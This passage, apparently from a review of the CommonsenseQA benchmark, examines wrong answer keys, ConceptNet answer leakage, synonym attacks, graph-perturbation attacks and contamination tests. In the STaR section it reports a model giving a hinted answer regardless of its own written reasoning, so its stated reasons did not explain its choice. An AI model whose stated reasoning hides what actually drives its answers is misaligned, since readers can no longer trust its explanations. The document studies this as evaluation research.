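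Rating options one at a time is biased against specific answers. In the toy car question, the correct answer is "child's room" and one distractor is "own home." People who rate the two separately should score "own home" at least as high, but people who see both can tell that the writer wanted the more precise answer. Nearly a third of the questions that Talmor and colleagues examined were of this kind, so the bias may account for a good share of the flags.

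The question about an unexpected decent outcome has a similar problem. People talk to each other after almost any event, so "talk to each other" should get a high rating when rated on its own. It looks weaker next to "thank god" because it has nothing to do with the outcome being good.

The majority vote is a lenient test of the key because people who see all the options can work out which answer the question writer probably had in mind, even if two answers are equally true. This test-taking skill can hide a badly written question. The true rate of bad keys is therefore probably between the 2.4% of conspicuous faults and the 22.4% of rating mismatches.

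### How much of the plateau the key explains

In the plausibility study, both kinds of human judgement went against the key on about 8 of the 115 questions, or 7%. These questions were flagged, and the majority vote on them also failed to match the key. This may be the most useful figure, because a model that always gave the best-supported answer would miss about the same share and score around 93%. With so few questions, the margin of error is nearly 5 points, so the practical ceiling could be between 88% and 98%.

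GPT-4o missed 12.7% of the development questions in 2024, so bad keys could explain about half of its errors. The best system in the 2026 tests missed 9% of 200 questions, a score within the margin of error of the estimated ceiling. Bad keys can therefore explain most of why the top scores have stopped rising, but probably not all the errors of models that score in the mid-80s.

Similarly, 11 of GPT-4's 18 mistakes on the 115 questions were on flagged ones. Removing the flagged questions raises its score from 84.3% to 92.0%. This increase overstates the effect of bad keys, because the flagged questions are exactly those where human ratings went against the key. Removing them would raise the score of any model that answers the way people do, even if some of the keys were right.

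A fine-tuned model can score higher than sensible answering alone would allow, because it can learn which of two good options these question writers tended to prefer. This may partly explain KEAR's 93.4% on the development set.

The missing evidence is whether strong models make the same mistakes. If models from different companies all reject the key in favour of the same option, the key is probably wrong. If their errors are scattered, the models are probably at fault. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a test on this idea using the answers of 114 models. They model the chance that a model's answer matches the key as

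*c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *c* is the chance of a match for a very weak model, and *d* is the chance for an extremely strong one. On a hard question with a correct key, strong models match the key more often than weak ones. On a question with a wrong key, they match it less often.

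Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flag the question if the formula fits better with *d* at 0. Using responses from several strong models, GPT-5.4 judged that about 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. A mistake that strong models share could therefore be counted as an error in the key.

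CommonsenseQA was not among the seven benchmarks they tested. The method needs only a record of which questions each model got right, so a tester could apply it to the development set without paying for new ratings.

The same analysis can reveal models that do too well. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its developers had trained it on the benchmark data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. A prompted model that scored 97% on CommonsenseQA would deserve the same suspicion, because it would have to match the key on many questions where people don't.

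## Scoring well without the intended knowledge

A model can answer a question correctly without knowing the everyday facts that the question depends on. A system that reads ConceptNet can exploit how the questions were built from the graph. A fine-tuned model can learn cues in the wording, and any model may have seen the questions and answers during training. Researchers have looked for all three problems on CommonsenseQA, and the evidence is strongest for the first.

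### Ruling out an option with ConceptNet

The invented distractor is usually the only option without a ConceptNet link to the question concept, so a program can eliminate it by looking up each option, without knowing anything about the question's subject. For this reason, Tel-Aviv University's leaderboard marks systems that use ConceptNet.

One of Xu and colleagues' examples for KEAR shows how this works. The question is "What has a surface with many sides?" and the options are tetrahedron, object, geometry problem, lake and triangle. ConceptNet has an AtLocation link between "surface" and every option except triangle. Xu and colleagues write that the graph helps rule out triangle because a triangle has no surface.

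The graph contains no such fact, though. It only lacks a link for "triangle", and that is a good clue here only because a crowd worker probably made up that option, while the other four came from the graph. The links don't help with the rest of the question either, because "lake" has the same link as "tetrahedron".

KEAR passes this clue to the language model as text. For each option, it looks for a direct link to the question concept, which the dataset supplies. If it finds one, it adds the triple to the input, so the model reads "surface AtLocation tetrahedron" beside that option. Otherwise, it adds one of the option's own triples, chosen for a high weight and an uncommon relation. The text added for "triangle" would therefore describe triangles without mentioning surfaces. A model trained on thousands of questions with this pattern could easily learn to avoid the option that looks different.

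We can estimate how much dropping one wrong option raises a model's accuracy. Suppose the model knows the answer to some questions and guesses at random on the rest. If its accuracy is *a*, it guesses on a share (1 − *a*)/0.8 of the questions. With one fewer option, the success rate of a guess rises from 1/5 to 1/4, so accuracy rises by (1 − *a*)/16. The table compares this estimate with the gains that Xu and colleagues measured on the development set.

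| Model | Without the graph | With ConceptNet triples | Gain | Gain expected from dropping one option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELECTRA-large | 82.1% | 85.2% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| DeBERTa-xxlarge | 83.8% | 86.4% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 84.6% | 86.7% | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Blind guessing would account for less than half of each gain, but models seldom guess blindly. DeBERTaV3-large got 15.4% of the questions wrong. If it chose the invented distractor in a quarter of those errors, then without that distractor it would switch to its next choice on about 3.9% of the questions. If that next choice were right 55% of the time, which is plausible for a strong model, the switch would account for the whole 2.1-point gain. The leak would explain much less if the model could already rule out the invented distractors easily.

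A cleaner test would tell the model only whether a link exists for each option. Research on an older type of graph system came close to this.

### Graph networks that mostly count links

KagNet, QA-GNN and similar systems process the graph with a separate neural network instead of adding it as text. The system finds the ConceptNet concepts mentioned in the question and one option, then extracts the part of the graph around them. A graph neural network assigns each concept a list of numbers and updates it over several rounds, using the neighbouring concepts and the relations that join them. The system combines the result with a language model's output to score the option. It scores all five options this way and picks the one with the highest score.

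KagNet processes the paths between question concepts and option concepts, and learns which paths to weigh most. QA-GNN adds the question and option to the graph as an extra node joined to the concepts they mention, and uses a language model to rate how relevant each concept is.

These systems appear to reason because they follow chains of facts. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested which components mattered by retraining KagNet, QA-GNN and a third system, MHGRN, with a method that prunes the parts a network doesn't need. The pruning could remove the numbers that identify each concept, and the pruned systems scored at least as well as the originals. The part that encodes the types of links was much harder to remove.

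Wang and colleagues then built a far simpler system, Graph Soft Counter. It gives each link a single number based only on its relation and the kinds of node at its two ends, such as a concept from the question or one from the option. It adds these numbers over two rounds to get a score. The system has about 3,000 adjustable parameters, compared with QA-GNN's 2.8 million. Wang and colleagues also tried plain counting, in which a small network takes as input only the number of links of each type. The table gives the scores of RoBERTa-large with each system on the in-house split.

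| Added to RoBERTa-large | Development set | In-house test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No graph | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| KagNet | 73.5% | 69.0% |
| MHGRN | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| QA-GNN | 76.5% | 73.4% |
| Plain counts of link types | 78.3% | 74.1% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 79.1% | 74.5% |

The counting models scored higher than every system that used the identities of the concepts. Graph Soft Counter did best with only the concepts mentioned in the question and the option, and its test score was lower (72.8%) when it used up to 128 concepts from the graph.

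So a program that counts links, without representing what a river or a bridge is, can add almost six points to RoBERTa's score. Part of this gain must come from the leak, because counting links exposes an option that has none. But the blind-guessing formula predicts a gain of only two points at this accuracy, and the counts also carry other information. A question mentions several concepts besides the one it started from, and an option with links to many of them is more likely to be right. This association is crude, but it draws on real content in ConceptNet.

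Results on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, support this second explanation. Its questions did not come from ConceptNet as CommonsenseQA's did, so the missing-link trick shouldn't work there, but Graph Soft Counter still raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 64.8% to 70.3%.

### Corrupting the graph

Altering the graph after training is another way to find out what these systems use. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two graph systems on top of BERT-base, froze them, changed every triple in their copy of ConceptNet, and measured accuracy on the in-house test.

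| ConceptNet after the change | Relation network | MHGRN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original graph | 56.9% | 57.2% |
| Relations swapped at random between triples | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Links moved to unrelated concepts | 53.4% | 52.2% |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.2% | 55.5% |
| No graph at all | 53.4% | 53.4% |

Swapping relations leaves every link in place, so a system that only checked whether a link existed would have kept its gain. Both systems lost all of theirs. This is evidence that they also used the relation labels, and it counts against the simplest version of the leak explanation.

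The trained program in the table chose new relations that made the triples implausible, and it received a reward when the system still answered correctly. For example, it changed the relation between "print" and "handwritten" from Antonym to NotDesires. Both systems kept a little over half of their gain with the altered graph. Raman and colleagues conclude that the systems don't use the graph as a person would. However, the program's reward depended on the right answers, so it may have found labels that worked as hints for these systems.

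In a user study, three people rated the ConceptNet paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily on questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths from the original graph scored 0.08 for relevance to the question and answer. A system can therefore pick the right answer while giving the most weight to facts that do little to explain it.

### The argument that the graph supplies knowledge

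Xu and colleagues explain their gain differently. They argue that ConceptNet holds curated facts that ordinary text may leave out, and that a model can answer better when given those facts. Reporting bias makes this argument reasonable, and the graph also gives a smaller model facts it had no room to store.

The strongest support comes from systems that learn from a graph without training on CommonsenseQA. In *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) automatically turned triples into multiple-choice questions. For example, one triple became "losing weight is for", with "being healthier" as the answer and "embedded software" and "buying things in store" as distractors. They trained RoBERTa-large on about 157,000 such questions from ConceptNet, WordNet and the database Wikidata, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA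 rose from 45.0% to 67.9%.

By the formula above, dropping one option could add only about 3.4 points at 45% accuracy, so the leak can't explain a 23-point gain. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions from ATOMIC, a separate graph about social events and how people react to them, and RoBERTa-large reached 64.2%. More than four fifths of the gain was therefore possible without any ConceptNet training. The model may mainly have learned to compare how plausible the answers are. ConceptNet and its companion sources added another 3.7 points.

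ConceptNet probably gives a system both useful knowledge and leaked information about the answers, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Systems that look up ConceptNet shouldn't be ranked alongside models that don't. Most of the recent scores avoid this problem because they come from prompted models that don't use the graph.

### Answering without the question

A model without the graph might still find clues to the answer in the text. The usual test is to train and score it with part of the input missing. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) did this in *Shortcutted Commonsense* for CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and ARCT. In PIQA, a model picks the better of two ways to do a physical task. In ARCT, it is given a claim and a reason and picks which of two assumptions connects them.

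On CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa-large scored 73.8% when given complete questions and 21.8% when given only the options. COMET(BART), a model with extra training on a commonsense knowledge base, scored 72.7% and 18.4% under the same conditions. Both options-only scores are within sampling error of the 20% expected from guessing. Both models scored 19.6% when given only the question, but this figure means little because they had no options to choose between.

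The options-only result supports the distractor design. Three of the options in each question set take turns as the correct answer, so a model can't learn that "bridge" is generally right and "waterfall" generally wrong. If the invented distractor's style gave it away, a model could have ruled it out without reading the question and scored about 25%. RoBERTa-large scored below that by more than chance would explain, so the invented distractor seems to stand out only to a system that can check the graph.

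The other benchmarks, except ARC-Challenge, were easier to answer from partial input. RoBERTa-large scored 73.5% on PIQA without seeing the task, only six points below its full score. On ARCT, it scored 78.5% without the reason and 83.1% with it. On ARC-Challenge, RoBERTa-large did no better than guessing from the options alone, but COMET(BART) scored 34.4%, where guessing gives 25%.

The test finds clues in the options alone or in the question alone, but not clues that depend on both. The question about a good sense of "humor" has such a clue, because the answer completes a stock phrase. Branco and colleagues also searched for single words that predict the correct option and found none strong enough to matter, but this search would miss a stock phrase split between question and answer too. The test doesn't examine the writers' recognisable styles, which are another possible source of clues.

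### Rewording the questions

Branco and colleagues then attacked the trained models with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with close synonyms until the model changes its answer. On an ARC-Challenge question, RoBERTa-large switched to a wrong option after TextFooler replaced "ability" with "capacity" in that option.

On CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa-large fell from 73.8% to 53.6%, a relative drop of 27%, and COMET(BART) fell from 72.7% to 50.1%, a relative drop of 31%. The table shows RoBERTa-large's results on this and the other benchmarks.

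| Benchmark | Random guessing | Original wording | After the attack | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 27% |
| ARCT | 50% | 83.1% | 47.6% | 43% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | 30.6% | 62% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 43.5% | 15.7% | 64% |

A person would rarely change an answer because of a synonym, so a loss of 20 points is a weakness. But the program searches for the particular change that makes the model fail, so ordinary rewording would lower the score less.

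The comparison between benchmarks is harder to interpret. CommonsenseQA questions and options are short, which leaves the program fewer words to change and may explain part of the smaller drop. Some of the changes may also have altered the correct answer, which would exaggerate the drop. Branco and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new sentences, whereas an earlier study of such attacks had recommended 0.98. On a benchmark where the more specific of two true answers is often the correct one, even a near-synonym can change which option is best.

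### Transfer to other benchmarks

A model that has learned general knowledge from one benchmark should do reasonably well on another. Branco and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on CommonsenseQA, PIQA, ARCT and ARC-Challenge, and tested each trained model on the other three benchmarks. The model trained on CommonsenseQA transferred best to each of the others, scoring 68.7% on PIQA, 62.7% on ARCT and 38.4% on ARC-Challenge. The researchers take this as a sign that CommonsenseQA has fewer misleading cues than the other benchmarks.

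For comparison, Ma and colleagues scored RoBERTa-large on PIQA without training it on any questions and got 67.6%. They used a different scoring method, but their result is close to the score after CommonsenseQA training, which suggests that the training added very little on PIQA.

RoBERTa-large scored 55.2% on CommonsenseQA after training only on PIQA, compared with 73.8% after training on CommonsenseQA itself. The 18.6-point difference comes from something specific to CommonsenseQA. This could be the kinds of knowledge it tests, its five-option format or the habits of its few main writers, but the experiment doesn't show which.

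### What BERT uses to choose an answer

Branco and colleagues looked for shortcuts by changing the input. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) examined the model's internals in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* and reached a more favourable conclusion.

The study examined BERT's attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on each other word as the model processes a sentence. For each head in the model's 12 layers of 12 heads, it recorded which word in the question an answer drew on most. If the heads worked at random, that word would belong to the question concept 10.5% of the time. The average across all heads was 12.4% before fine-tuning and 17.4% after, and the best single head reached 49.2%.

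Fine-tuned BERT chose the option with the strongest top-layer link to the question concept 45.9% of the time, averaged over the heads. With five options, chance would give 20%. BERT was also more accurate when more of the 12 heads linked the right option most strongly to the question concept. It got 20.9% of questions right when none did, 68.2% when six did and 100% when all 12 did, although that last group had only 36 questions.

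This pattern could simply mean that the attention heads and the final answer reflect the same preference. Cui and colleagues' pruning experiment is closer to a causal test. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the heads that most often linked the right option to the question concept than when they removed the others.

They also checked two simpler explanations. Choosing the option that appeared most often alongside the question concept in a million Wikipedia articles gave the correct answer to only 18.2% of questions, which is no better than guessing. And 15.8% of the pairs of question concept and correct answer in their evaluation questions also appeared in the training questions, too few to explain BERT's score of 58.6%. This overlap still matters for KEAR, which looks up similar training questions. For the question about a surface with many sides, it retrieved one about a carved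 object with a smooth surface, whose answer was also "tetrahedron".

Cui and colleagues conclude that BERT uses relevant commonsense knowledge to answer. This conclusion is fair but limited, because they measured knowledge of the link between two concepts, and four of the five options are linked to the question concept. Their results rule out the crudest shortcuts but leave open whether BERT understood the details that the question writer added. Its low scores on questions whose answer must meet two conditions suggest that it often did not.

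### Searching the training text

Contamination is a different problem because the model might have the knowledge, but its score isn't evidence of that if it has already seen the answers. The 2025 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes how this usually happens. Web crawlers collect pages that list benchmark questions, and users paste questions into chatbots whose conversations may become training data.

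*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to measure contamination. The most direct method is to search the training text for runs of words from the benchmark. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, and Branco and colleagues did it for CommonsenseQA. Branco's group marked a development question as contaminated if any eight consecutive words from it appeared in one of several large collections of training text, including English Wikipedia, news articles, books and web pages.

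About 62 of the questions (5.1%) had overlaps, and neither model did better on these than on the rest. RoBERTa-large scored 72.6% on the questions with overlaps and 73.9% on the others, and COMET(BART) scored 71.0% and 72.7%. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect. An eight-word match may also be an ordinary phrase that gives no clue to the answer.

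The larger limitation is that most of those collections date from 2019 or earlier, so there was little time for them to include copies of a dataset from late 2018. Later models were trained on far more of the web, which now has many copies of CommonsenseQA with the development answers.

Leaked text can raise benchmark scores. HellaSwag, a similar benchmark, took many of its passages from the website WikiHow. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a group of French and English language models, reports that the small open model OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on HellaSwag items with exact matches in its training data. Some of the filters that developers use to select high-quality text also raised the share of leaked items. CommonsenseQA should be less exposed to this kind of leak because crowd workers wrote its questions from scratch, so the questions would leak only if the training data included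 a copy of the dataset.

### Asking the model to fill in missing words

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to question the models themselves. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) hid words that were hard to guess from context and asked the model to supply them. A model that keeps getting such words right has probably memorised the text.

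The method was first checked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions published after GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended. The model correctly filled in 6.6% of the words hidden from the questions. After it was deliberately trained on the questions, it got 84.8% right.

They then tried the test questions from CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. The table shows the share of hidden words that each model recovered, excluding words that a smaller model could guess.

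| Model | CommonsenseQA (86 words) | ARC-Challenge (about 50 words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1.2% | 13.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this amounts to two words for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. Ravichander and colleagues found largely no evidence of contamination. The contrast with GPT-4's score on ARC-Challenge suggests that the method could have detected contamination.

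The result applies only to the hidden test questions, while most published scores come from the development set. Training on the full public release would have included both sets, but the development questions could have spread more widely on their own because they come with answers. The method also detects only text that the model can reproduce. A model that saw a question twice could have learned its answer without being able to recall the exact words.

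Developers train commercial models not to repeat training text word for word. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, warns that direct checks on closed models may be unreliable for this reason. Its researchers avoided the problem by building a new test from text that had never been public. The two OpenAI models in the CommonsenseQA check date from 2023 and early 2024, so the check doesn't cover the GPT-6 models.

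### Replacing the options

The remaining approach is to change the test items. A model that has memorised the answers should then lose more points than one that understands the questions. *VarBench* applies this to CommonsenseQA by keeping each question and replacing its answer options. A language model proposed up to 10 new correct answers and 20 new wrong ones per question, and experts checked that each was in the right group. Each run drew a new set of options, and the scores are averages over five runs.

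All 13 models in the main comparison scored lower with the new options. *VarBench* reports relative drops of 3.5% to 9.2%, but these appear to have been calculated by dividing by the new score. Relative to the original score, the drops are 3.3% to 8.4%, or about 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The table shows some of these drops.

| Model | Original options | New options | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
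| OpenChat 3.5 | 87.8% | 81.3% | 6.5 |
| SeaLLM v2.5 7B | 83.9% | 77.5% | 6.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 72.5% | 66.4% | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 76.3% | 71.9% | 4.5 |
| Phi 3 Mini | 74.9% | 72.4% | 2.5 |

Shuffling the original options had almost no effect on the average score across 15 models, which was 73.3% before and after, but new options lowered it to 69.1%. The models therefore weren't relying on a memory of which position held the correct answer, and the drop came from the new options themselves.

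Contamination is one explanation for that fall. The two models with the highest original scores also lost the most, as we would expect if they had seen the answers. But OpenChat's lead over Llama 3 Instruct 8B, which had looked suspicious, only shrank from 11.5 points to 9.5 with the new options. If memorised answers had produced that lead, most of it should have disappeared. OpenChat may instead have trained on the benchmark's training questions and learned their style, an advantage that new options would only partly remove.

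The other explanation is that the new questions are harder or more often faulty. *VarBench*'s instructions to the language model use as an example the revolving door question, whose original answer is "bank". The new correct answers include "laboratory" and "data center", and the new wrong ones include "museum" and "university". A museum has valuable things to protect and may well have a revolving door, so choosing it over "laboratory" is weak evidence that a model lacks common sense.

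A small share of such questions would be enough to produce the whole fall. If a model scores 73% on sound questions and 20% on broken ones, its score would drop by about four points if another 8% of the questions were broken. About 7% of the original questions, which people wrote and checked, seem to have a wrong or doubtful answer key. A similar rate is plausible for questions with options from a language model, even after expert review.

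Some of the new distractors should also be easier than the old ones. "Zoo" and "beach resort" are weak alternatives to "bank", and the method doesn't require new distractors to share a ConceptNet relation with the answer. Easier distractors would raise scores and could hide some contamination. We can't tell how these effects balance out without human scores on the new questions.

When *VarBench* changed the numbers in GSM8K's school maths problems, models lost 24% to 59% of their original scores, although larger numbers also made the arithmetic harder. Scores fell less on commonsense questions. The paper suggests that these questions may have leaked less, that models may adapt more easily to new words than to new numbers, or that the method may be worse at exposing contamination in verbal tasks. The evidence doesn't support the claim that memorised answers produce most of a typical CommonsenseQA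 score, but they could still add a few points, especially for a particular model.

The hidden test set would be a better check, because a prompted model that had memorised the development answers should score much lower on it. Some fine-tuned systems already show a gap of about five points between the two sets, so the comparison would have to account for that.

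## Knowledge, reasoning and whose common sense

Several abilities could produce a correct answer on CommonsenseQA, so it is unclear which one the answer shows. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the trait it is meant to. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself.

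### The skills that people use

Talmor and colleagues sampled 100 development questions at random and recorded the skills a person would use to answer each one. They drew each question as a small graph that links the answer to concepts in the question, and sometimes to unstated ones, and they labeled each link with a skill. For the question about watching water fall on a river, the graph might join "bridge" to "river" with a spatial link and "waterfall" to "getting wet" with a cause-and-effect link.

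| Skill | What the person has to know | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | A appears near B | 41% |
| Cause and effect | A causes B | 23% |
| Parts | A has B as one of its parts | 23% |
| Purpose | A is the purpose of B | 18% |
| Membership | A belongs to the larger class B | 17% |
| Social | By convention, A goes with B | 15% |
| Activity | People do A in the context of B | 8% |
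| Definition | A is a definition of B | 6% |
| Preconditions | A must hold before B can happen | 3% |

Talmor and colleagues report an average of 1.75 skills per question, but the shares in the table add up to only 1.54. Presumably some questions use the same skill twice, and the table counts it once.

On these figures, a CommonsenseQA score reflects knowledge of where things are and what they consist of more than knowledge of how people behave. The sample is only 100 questions, so the margin of error is about 10 points for the spatial share and 7 for the social share. The labels also describe how the researchers thought a person would answer, and a model may arrive at the same option differently.

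### Common sense or general knowledge

Some of the questions may not test common sense. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from "referenced" knowledge, which people can look up. For example, it is common sense that mountains are high, but the height of Mount Fuji is referenced knowledge. Three postgraduate researchers labelled 100 questions from the development set and, by majority vote, classed 27 as referenced (27%, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points). Their agreement was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

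Do and colleagues then extended the labels to 300 questions and tested four models. The percentages fit 233 commonsense questions and 67 referenced ones.

| Model | Commonsense questions | Referenced questions | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Pro | 75.5% | 80.6% | 5.1 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 75.1% | 76.1% | 1.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.1% | 79.1% | 7.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.4% | 68.7% | 7.3 |

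They conclude that commonsense questions are harder for models than questions that need only recall. The evidence is weak. The largest gap is about five of the 67 referenced questions, and the margin of error on each gap is about 11 percentage points. All four models show a gap in the same direction, but they answered the same questions, so a chance difference in the questions' difficulty would have affected all four.

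Even if the gap is real, it may come from the answer key, because a question about what people generally believe can have two or three defensible answers, while a question about a fact usually has one.

Whether the 27% is a fault is also debatable. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Do and colleagues cite, calls the boundaries between these kinds of knowledge "extremely vague". Liu and Singh's older definition of common sense is the basic facts that most people know, and many of the referenced questions would fit it. On that reading, CommonsenseQA tests everyday world knowledge, and its name is somewhat misleading.

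### Five kinds of question that BERT-large found easy or hard

Talmor and colleagues picked out surface clues, granularity and double conditions in their error analysis of BERT-large, and they also covered negation and factual questions. A question could have more than one label.

| Type | Share | BERT-large | What the example asks | Correct answer | Distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
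| Surface clues | 35% | 77.7% | how a car might get off a freeway | exit ramp | driveway |
| Negation or opposites | 7% | 42.8% | where the stapler might be if I can't find it | desk drawer | desktop |
| Factual | 13% | 38.4% | how many hours are in a day | twenty four | week |
| Different granularity | 31% | 35.4% | where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop | iowa | town |
| Two conditions | 23% | 23.8% | what you can do on a hot day to enjoy something cool and sweet | eat ice cream | fresh cake |

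A program could answer the freeway question by association, because "exit" goes so naturally with "get off" and "freeway". Association is a poor guide in the stapler question because it suggests the desktop, where staplers often sit. A person would probably see a stapler there, so failing to find it makes the drawer more likely.

In the ice cream question, ice cream is the only option that is both sweet and cool, so a model that matches on "sweet" alone has no reason to prefer it to cake. The pork chop question is different because better reasoning doesn't help much. A shopper in Iowa may well be in a town, and corner shops sell pork chops in many places. A test-taker has reason to choose "Iowa" only if they know that the state is famous for its pigs and guess that the writer had this in mind.

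The groups are very small. The 38.4% on factual questions, for example, is five right out of 13. The sample also seems harder for BERT-large than the whole development set. If every question had at least one label, BERT-large got at most about 52 of the 100 right, compared with about 62% on the whole set.

### Writing out the reasoning

Writing out reasoning steps helps models on school maths but has little benefit on CommonsenseQA, which suggests that CommonsenseQA questions don't need several steps of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that writing out the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but describes the gain on CommonsenseQA as minimal. Across the two 2022 papers on prompting, it raised PaLM's CommonsenseQA score by about a point and lowered Codex's by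 about three.

The worked examples show how little reasoning there is to write out. In one, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the correct answer is "populated areas". The reasoning is that populated areas have many people, while race tracks, deserts, apartments and roadblocks don't. This mostly restates the question, and race tracks do have many people on race days.

The result was much the same with the stronger models available by 2024. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models with and without written reasoning. Without worked examples in the prompt, nine models scored higher when answering directly, four scored higher with reasoning, and one scored the same both ways. The average was 79.2% for direct answers and 77.9% with reasoning. GPT-4o scored 87.3% answering directly and 86.5% with reasoning. The study also tested ten of the models with seven worked examples in the prompt.

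| Model | No examples, direct | No examples, reasoning | Seven examples, direct | Seven examples, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 68.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 79.0% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.1% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.9% | 82.5% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.4% | 83.5% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
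| Qwen 2 72B | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 88.4% |

With examples in the prompt, reasoning raised the scores of six of the ten models, but usually by a point or less. Reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 6.4 points without examples and by 2.5 points with them, so part of the loss may have come from how it formatted its replies. On GSM8K, writing out its reasoning raised the same model's score from 18.5% to 85.4%.

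Sprague and colleagues attribute the contrast to the written steps, which in maths and formal logic let a model carry out a calculation and keep track of intermediate results. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. A CommonsenseQA question involves no similar calculation. Writing out steps may even hurt when two options are defensible, because a model can argue for "own home" as easily as for "child's room".

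### Right answers with empty reasons

Written reasoning helped much more in an earlier experiment with a weaker model. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples and had it write a reason and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasons that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. For questions the model got wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for a reason that led to it.

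| GPT-J | Development set |
| --- | --- |
| Prompted with examples, direct answer | 20.9% |
| Prompted with examples, reasoning | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned on its own reasons | 68.8% |
| The same, plus reasons written after seeing the answer | 72.5% |

A model fine-tuned to give reasons with its answers scored 12.5 points higher than one fine-tuned on answers alone. One of its reasons was that castles are places where kings feel safe, which is a single fact and hardly a chain of inference. The gain may therefore come largely from the model recalling a relevant fact before it chooses an answer.

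Some correct answers came with reasons that did not explain them. Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that "learning about science would increase knowledge" and chose "increased knowledge". Asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs home, it correctly chose "tree" but gave the reason that "squirrels are not small dogs".

One odd case is about Billy, who buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The model reasoned that people can wait for flights at an airport, yet it answered "train station", the answer in the key. In that version of the experiment, the model had seen hints containing the right answer during training, and it had apparently learned to give the hinted answer regardless of its reasoning.

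These cases pass the filter because Zelikman and colleagues checked only whether the final answer was correct, and a blind guess is sometimes right. Maths answers are much harder to guess. When Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K answers from Google's LaMDA model, the reasoning was sound in all but two.

Human explanations of CommonsenseQA answers are often no better than a model's. Twenty crowd workers ranked three explanations for each of ten questions, and they were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanation to one written by a person. Zelikman and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people. The explanation "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times in one version of the human-written set.

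### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A model does a great deal of computation before it produces its first word, and it might make a short inference then, such as that cake isn't cool, without writing anything. If so, the small effect of chain of thought would mean only that these inferences are short.

The 2026 results of Duan and colleagues fit this view. Qwen3.8-27B gained six points on CommonsenseQA when it reasoned first, and SII-Decision-27B, trained on its answers, did as well without writing any reasoning. Training may have taught the model to reason internally, or only which answers to prefer. We can't tell which from the scores, but the six-point gain counts against the idea that reasoning never helps on this benchmark.

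The remaining evidence on models trained to reason at length comes mostly from other tests and is mixed. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) includes 72 domains where extended thinking brings little or no benefit, and general knowledge questions are often among them. *OptimalThinkingBench* itself gives examples in which longer thinking led a model to a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that switching on thinking in Qwen3 models made almost no difference on tasks that mainly need recall.

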